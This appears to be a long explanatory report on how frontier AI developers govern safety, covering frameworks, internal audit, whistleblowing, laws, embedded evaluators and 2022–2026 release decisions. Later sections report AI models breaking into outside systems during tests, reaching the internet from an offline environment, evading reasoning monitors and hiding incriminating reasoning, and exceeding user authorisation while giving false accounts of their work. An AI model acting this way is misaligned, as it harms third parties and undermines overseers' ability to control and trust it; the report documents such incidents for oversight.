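The table shows the four frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not list internal deployment separately from release, so the table shows whether each framework covers the dangers most likely to arise from internal deployment, such as loss of control. The people listed as able to overrule a decision can do so because they run or control the company, regardless of what is in its framework.

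| | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | In-house teams, with automated tests and red-teaming | In-house teams, with some outside experts | In-house teams, with some outside experts | In-house teams, relying heavily on numerical benchmarks |
| Who advises | Staff who write the safety case | Reviewers from several disciplines | Staff who recommend whether to release | Staff assigned to each main risk |
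| Who decides | A Google governance body | A leadership team | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Management |
| Who can overrule | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board | Mark Zuckerberg | The chief executive and the board | Elon Musk |
| Conditions for halting training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangers linked to internal deployment | Misalignment and automated AI research | Neither loss of control nor automated AI research | Advanced autonomy, including AI research | Loss of control |
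| Who can amend the framework | The company | The company | The company, after its chief responsible AI officer reviews the change | The company |

xAI has conditions for halting a release but none for halting training, so a bad result halfway through a run creates no duty to stop. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and nothing can reduce the risk. But its framework covers only cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. A Meta model that evaded its engineers' control would not cross a threshold for that reason alone.

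### Do the frameworks leave too much to judgement?

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" can determine whether a threshold applies, and two honest specialists may read them differently. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the outcome depended less on that one judgement.

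Developers have reasons for the loose wording. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because such tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for similar reasons. xAI's numerical benchmarks are more precise, but they don't help much if they measure the wrong thing.

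That is a fair defence of loosely worded thresholds, but a company can still decide in advance how to treat doubt. Harrow could promise to treat a result as over the threshold if its plausible range reaches 50%. With 40 volunteers, any result above about 35% would then require the safeguards, and some harmless models would be delayed. With 160 volunteers, the cutoff would rise to about 42%, so a developer that wanted fewer false alarms would have a good reason to pay for larger trials.

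The chief executive's role is a more serious problem, because the person responsible for sales also decides whether to give up sales over a doubtful result. Developers can reply that somebody has to decide, that a chief executive can question the specialists every day, and that the board can dismiss one who chooses badly. Anthropic also shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously. But launching at 45% would not be a breach if the chief executive and the officer had approved the reasoning.

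Sharma proposes that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before it ends. Anyone who overrides the pause would have to record their reasons before release. He also proposes that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. At Harrow's rate of $400 million for six weeks, that comes to about $860 million. The calculation takes little work, and a board that had set the money aside in January would find it much easier to delay a launch in September.

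The companies' power to amend their own frameworks matters even more. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic put five versions into force between February and July 2026. One of the April versions strengthened outside scrutiny by requiring the trust to approve the choice of reviewers. The framework had guaranteed all staff with regular clearance access to fully unredacted reports, but the July version narrowed that guarantee to at least 200 employees because some of the information was very sensitive.

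In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The delay was trivial, and the company reasonably argued that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. But critics worry because a company with a worse reason could also relax a requirement after missing it.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it would deal with the risk through other policies. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the removal of risk areas and warned that the framework's list of changes was incomplete.

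Both companies argue that they must be able to revise their rules as they learn more about their models. That seems right, but the revisions don't have to apply immediately. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so a developer with the same procedure could, with its board's agreement, loosen a threshold on the morning of a launch. If a looser rule could not apply to models already in testing, Harrow's chief executive would still have to keep January's promise in September, and the specialists could improve the rule for the next model.

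## Who checks that the safety process is followed?

A developer can publish a good safety framework and still launch a model without running one of the tests it requires. Somebody has to compare what staff did with the framework and report any gap to a person who can act on it. Most listed companies divide this work among three groups, an arrangement called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI developers could adopt it.

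The first line is the people who build and sell the product and their managers, up to the chief scientist or chief technology officer. They are responsible for managing the risks their work creates. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance staff, who help the first line manage risk and challenge them when they do it badly. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's controls work. It reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, so part-time directors don't have to depend on what executives tell them.

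### A skipped evaluation

Suppose the framework at Harrow, the invented developer, requires the biology trial to use the final version of a model. The volunteers finish in August. Engineers then train the model for another month, and nobody repeats the trial, because it would take three weeks. The launch file still records the trial as passed.

The research lead should catch this, since she ordered the extra training. She should repeat the trial or report the gap to the chief scientist, who answers to the chief executive. But she has a launch date to meet, and she may believe that a month of training on writing software can't have changed the model's knowledge of biology.

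If she says nothing, the risk team should find the gap by asking which version of the model produced each result. The team answers to a chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. If the team asks only whether the model passed, the answer will be yes. One criticism of the three lines that Schuett mentions is that risk staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them.

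An internal auditor would probably check Harrow's test records months after a model's release. She would compare the version numbers in the records with those of the released models and report any mismatch to the board's audit committee, whose members can ask the chief executive to explain. Customers would already have been using the model for months, so the audit mostly helps prevent the next skipped trial.

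The more she examines, the more she is likely to find. Suppose Harrow released 20 versions in a year and two missed a required test. If she picks five at random, she has a 45% chance of including at least one of the two, and if she picks ten, a 76% chance. Comparing version numbers is quick, so she might as well check all 20. But judging whether each trial was any good could take weeks, so she would have to judge only a sample.

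### The chief risk officer

Schuett makes the chief risk officer solely accountable for the risk-management process, while the heads of research and product remain responsible for the risks themselves. The officer's direct access to the board's risk committee matters most when the chief executive wants to launch. Harrow's risk officer could tell the committee on Monday that the biology trial was out of date, without asking anyone's permission. She would find that easier if the chief executive couldn't dismiss her without the board's approval, which is why international banking supervisors expect banks to require that approval before removing a chief risk officer.

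Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fits this scheme neatly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks like a second line because it only makes recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer runs and interprets the safety policy, but also approves releases with the chief executive. Schuett puts lawyers with decision-making power in the first line. By the same reasoning, the officer belongs partly in the first line and is checking some of his own decisions.

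### Is internal audit worth having?

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) uses "internal audit" only for a unit that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, though the phrase often means any audit that a company carries out on itself. He argues that such a unit could find risk controls that seem adequate but don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from worried staff.

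In 2022 he found that the big technology companies had internal auditors who mostly neglected AI's risks to society, and that the smaller research laboratories usually had no internal auditors. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not.

The evidence that the three lines model reduces risk is thin. Schuett (2022) found no high-quality study of whether it works, although 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 said their organisations used it. There is a little more evidence on internal audit itself. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured managers' perceptions rather than how often things went wrong.

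Critics of the model say that companies reward the first line for profit, that risk staff sit too close to the people they challenge and often know less than them, and that when several groups share responsibility, none of them takes it. Schuett accepts much of this and adds that auditors create friction and can fall under managers' influence. He argues that these faults come mainly from how a company sets up the model and whom it hires. He may be right, but this makes the case for internal audit hard to test, because a defender can blame any failure on how a particular company applied the model.

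I would be tempted to say that a cheap precaution doesn't need much evidence.

 

An audit team of ten people costs a few million dollars a year, a tiny fraction of the $400 million that Harrow would lose by waiting six weeks. The team would not have to prevent much to pay for itself. The practical questions are harder to settle than the cost. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors should cover, how much technical information they should see, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should audit. Outsiders are more independent, but hiring them means sharing the company's secrets more widely. An annual audit would be too infrequent for a developer that releases a new model every two months.

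### What could an ethics board add?

Some companies appoint an ethics board, a group of people, often from outside the company, who consider whether a product or project is acceptable. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists five choices a company faces in setting one up: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources.

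A board can fail solely because of who is on it. Google announced an outside AI council in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees and others objected to some of its members.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, shows the limits of an advisory vote. In 2022 its ethics board voted 8–4 against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, which led Axon to pause the project, but a board can use the threat of mass resignation only once. Axon's board did at least know about the plan early enough to vote on it.

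Meta's Oversight Board can make binding decisions, but only on whether particular posts stay up, where a mistake does Meta little harm. A frontier developer would find it much harder to give outsiders a binding vote on a release. If it did, they would need their own staff and the right to see test records. Without these, Harrow's ethics board would have to base its vote on the launch file's statement that the biology trial had been passed.

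### Expert opinion and outside ratings

By 2023, experts largely agreed on the basic safety practices that AGI developers should follow. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 specialists from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 statements on what these developers should do, and 51 (55%) replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed at least somewhat that developers should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits of their models, restrict unsafe uses, and run red-teaming exercises. People who care about safety were probably more likely to reply, and it is easy to endorse practices that others would have to carry out. The survey is therefore better evidence of what counted as good practice in 2023 than of what companies were doing.

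The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has outside experts grade developers in six areas. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked it first in five of the areas, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Mistral, the French developer, came last, and it, xAI and DeepSeek received failing grades. Ranking first does not require a high grade, since Anthropic also came first in the summer of 2025 with a C+.

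*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including some on risk governance. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. Many of the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising for policies a year or two old.

Both ratings rest largely on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies, but they write their own answers. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three private laboratories that had tested its models. Such an answer shows that outside testing took place, and readers can check it against the published results. But no rating of this kind would detect Harrow's skipped trial, because the framework and the launch file would both look fine. A developer can also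 raise its score by writing a better policy, whether or not anybody follows it.

### When staff raise the alarm

The employees who were supposed to run a safety test are the people most likely to know if it was skipped. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said he had put at risk equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from the promise.

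In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws usually protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them came from legal activity. They asked companies to stop punishing employees who criticised them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed.

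Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

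The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a software engineer who happened to see Harrow's version numbers might not qualify. It also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people an employee may safely tell.

That omission mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. Other employees can't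 tell either, so the dismissals could discourage them from talking to evaluators whichever account is true.

### What the law requires

Apart from the conditions that two attorneys general placed on OpenAI, a few laws and agreements deal with how developers govern safety internally. New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

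| | What it requires | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents; summarise for the state the risks of internal use; protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
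| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Give named people responsibility for risk, for monitoring it and for assurance; normally use outside evaluators | The European Commission's AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's own auditor and committee | No legal penalty |

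SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but lets the company decide what these should be. Skipping the biology trial would therefore break the law if Harrow's framework promised to test the final version of every model, but probably not if it promised tests "where appropriate", so developers have a reason to promise less.

The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.25% of what Harrow would lose by waiting six weeks. A chief executive who thought only about money would pay the fine rather than wait, though a public lawsuit would do more damage than the fine. European fines are large enough to affect the decision. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual turnover would be about $2 billion, based on its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

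The EU code also comes closest to requiring three lines of defence. It separates the managers responsible for a risk from the people who monitor it and the people who give the board assurance about it, and suggests a chief risk officer for monitoring and a head of internal audit for assurance. The code has already affected which risks companies cover. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the document it uses to meet legal requirements in California and Europe includes harmful manipulation, one of the risks named in the code.

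Regulators can also use older laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, citing the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has tested these allegations. If the subpoena allegation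 is true, even a state that can legally demand documents struggled to learn what had happened inside the company.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its four layers resemble the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. Companies monitor their models, a separate team checks that the monitoring works, an outsider checks again, and an independent committee of directors receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although he described it as "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety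 Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards themselves.

### Evaluators inside the building

Before autumn 2026, outside evaluators usually tested finished or nearly finished models for a short time. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match the pledge.

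Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should do this job for a laboratory if they have other significant business with it.

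The companies and evaluators then negotiated over what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings without such control. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It added that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

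On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had moved into its offices. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as colleagues. They can't see customers' data, legally protected exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It may black out passages in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

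OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has a six-week pilot. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

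These arrangements are more limited than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though thezvi quotes terms that let Apollo disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships. This isn't the access Altman promised, though OpenAI has a fair point that the four organisations will see far more than outsiders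 used to.

### Can outside audit make up for weak internal checks?

Outsiders have already found faults that the companies' own processes let through. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported on three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. An internal auditor might have found the same problems but been reluctant to put them in writing.

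An evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR and some other nonprofits avoid this by funding their own work, but their reliance on donations limits how many people they can send. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and this works tolerably well because regulators can punish bad auditors and American rules bar an auditor from a direct business relationship with its client. Those rules would prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic's accounts.

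Access matters at least as much. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published in June about the model GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had received sensitive information. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face breach and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or made mistakes. Longer stays and more staff would help investigators analyse the material, but they would still lack any records that the company never made.

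Evaluators also have no standard for frontier AI comparable to the one financial auditors use. That standard is published and detailed, so two firms auditing the same company should reach similar answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers advice, but a standard carries less weight when the companies under examination write it. The science is also immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results reveal much about settings other than the ones tested. An evaluator can still check whether a company follows its own framework, which is the question Harrow's skipped trial raises, but a company could pass that check by following a weak one.

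Even that check depends on what the evaluator came to examine. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, covers only OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception. A similar team at Harrow could do excellent work for six weeks without opening the biology file. Schuett (2022) recommends using outside audits alongside internal ones because outsiders lack context, companies hesitate to share secrets with them, and their audits usually cover only one point in time.

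An internal auditor could check the version numbers for every launch, and an outside evaluator could then check whether she had done so and whether managers had listened. If Harrow has no internal auditor, the evaluator must do her job as well, with less time and fewer documents. The evaluator might also find the missing trial a few days before launch. Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have described agreements that provide for access and publication, but they haven't mentioned any right to make the company delay a launch.

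## What happened when safety and speed conflicted?

Outside evaluators who can't delay a launch themselves depend on the developer's willingness to wait. In the best-known disputes from 2022 to 2025, managers mostly kept to their schedules. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held models back or paused training, sometimes for weeks. That could mean their safety structures had begun to work, but outsiders can rarely tell who made each decision or why.

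### Four cases from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve the release of OpenAI's most capable models by either company. In late 2022, while hurrying to put GPT-4 into Bing, Microsoft tried out an early, little-tested version on some of the search engine's users in India without that approval. The board's authority depended on Microsoft being willing to wait. The breach had almost no consequences for Microsoft, since the wider launch went ahead a few months later.

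According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's outside directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed his account.

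In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI's leaders allocated the chips, which products and other research also needed. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said that the leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never got close to 20%.

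OpenAI kept the chips, and the team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Sutskever had also taken part in Altman's dismissal, so he may have had other reasons to go. Days later, the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike made the dispute public by accusing OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

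The promise was also weaker than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, OpenAI could keep the promise by giving the team 2% of the new total.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and interpret images, in the same month that Leike resigned. The company's leaders had set the launch for 13 May, a day before Google's developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that staff had to squeeze tests of whether the model could help with catastrophic misuse into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI kept to its date, which left the safety team exhausted. The company said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

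OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had looked for weaknesses in GPT-4o before its release. This is consistent with the employees' account, because outsiders can spend months on early versions of a model while the company's own staff get only a week with the final one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a developer's tests of a model and their results. So people were using Google's most capable model before outsiders could check what the company knew about its dangers. Google chose the launch date, which fell during a run of competing launches. Journalists noticed the missing card, and Google published a short one about three weeks after launch. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

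Google said the first release was experimental, that it had tested the model beforehand, and that it was keeping its public commitments. The tests may well have been thorough. But Google did not disclose until its fuller report in June that a version of the model had reached an early-warning level for helping cyberattackers, though not the danger threshold itself, and outsiders would want to know that before a launch.

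### Restricted models and the first pauses of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a public release could have helped attackers break into systems before anyone fixed them. Management based the decision on the company's own tests. Anthropic said in the model's system card, a longer kind of model card, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The company gave up public sales but could still offer the model to approved organisations, as ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes. The public first heard of Mythos through a leak that Fortune reported in March, and learned of the restriction from Anthropic.

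OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff at about the same stage of development. The model could work on hard problems for long periods, which gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Limited internal use produced kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests. Staff temporarily lost the model, but OpenAI had not promised it to any customer. Outsiders know about the pause because OpenAI described it afterwards in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

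Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July other OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face and four more services that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI then had to decide whether it could safely keep training such models. It immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs and product work continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

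OpenAI did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which refers to the two weeks as already over. It said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no figure. OpenAI was on course to use up about $1.7 billion in cash every two weeks in 2026, but the pause stopped only part of its work, and it could presumably use some of the idle chips elsewhere. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also had to pay for more monitoring and said it would not pass that cost directly on to customers.

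Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had got into real organisations' systems during tests, as eWeek notes. Anthropic then halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It reported both steps at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause delayed some research, but Anthropic kept selling the models it had already released.

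### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It delayed Astra's release and parts of its development while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it told reporters that the model had crossed the threshold, which until then "had remained theoretical", in the words of Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

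Two days later OpenAI released Astra. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept only the most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a small group of trusted testers. The delay from the first warning to the release lasted at most about four weeks, and outsiders had two days to react to the finding that the model was Critical.

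OpenAI had reasons to think the release was safe. When it tested whether models could be tricked into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also built tests, based on the Hugging Face breach, that tempted models to attack the systems around them. Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

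There was also evidence on the other side. As one safeguard, OpenAI uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That is a reasonable argument for releasing Astra, but the trend is bad for a company that relies on this kind of monitoring.

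OpenAI's statements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September don't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so its role is unclear. Company leaders brief the committee before major releases, so its members presumably saw Astra's results. They may have insisted on the delay or approved one that managers had already chosen. They may have asked for a longer delay and been refused, although that seems less likely because they have the power to halt a release.

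### What has happened since September

Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). He controls Meta, so the decision was ultimately his, whoever first proposed it. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry had no need to slow down together, so presenting Meta as a company that waits when it should helped his argument. Outsiders can't easily judge what Meta had found or how much the delay hurt the company.

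OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model got limited internet access from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software flagged this after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. So they seem to have acted roughly two hours late, unless they rated this alert as less serious or had contained the model in some other way.

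OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day break, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the break, it had AI agents attack its research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet access. OpenAI fixed these and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

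The public heard about the restart three weeks after it happened. In October METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had found in a separate review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was not the model involved in the 20 September incident. In internal tests, Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or hadn't done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi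 Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits.

Jain explained the decision to the press, but OpenAI did not say who had made it. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, an awkward time because OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. The decision probably did OpenAI little harm. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, although most of the incidents with its models had occurred in its own tests.

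Anthropic paused twice in November, once on pretraining and once on general releases. It could afford these pauses more easily because it had plenty of cash from its stock-market listing earlier that month.

### Who made the decisions?

The table sorts the cases by who made the final decision, as far as the public knows. An incident counts as outside pressure if a model reached other people's systems.

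| Who decided | Speed won | Safety won, at least for a time |
|---|---|---|
| A standing safety body | None known | None known |
| Executives or managers, with no known outside pressure | Bing test in India; Superalignment's computing power; GPT-4o; Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview; OpenAI's long-running model; GPT-6 Astra; Meta's Muse delay; GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's November delay |
| Executives or managers, after an incident that affected outsiders | None known | OpenAI's August and September pauses; Anthropic's August pause |

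Some of these placements are uncertain. OpenAI was preparing Astra while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach, so outside pressure may have lengthened Astra's delay. The Muse delay may belong in the bottom row if it was a response to Meta's own incident.

Safety staff seem to have had some influence, even though the top row is empty. Press reports traced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised, and somebody on duty stopped the training run on 20 September. But overruling an executive is much harder than advising one who agrees with you. Executives got their way in the conflicts that staff described openly, which were over Superalignment's computing power and GPT-4o's tests.

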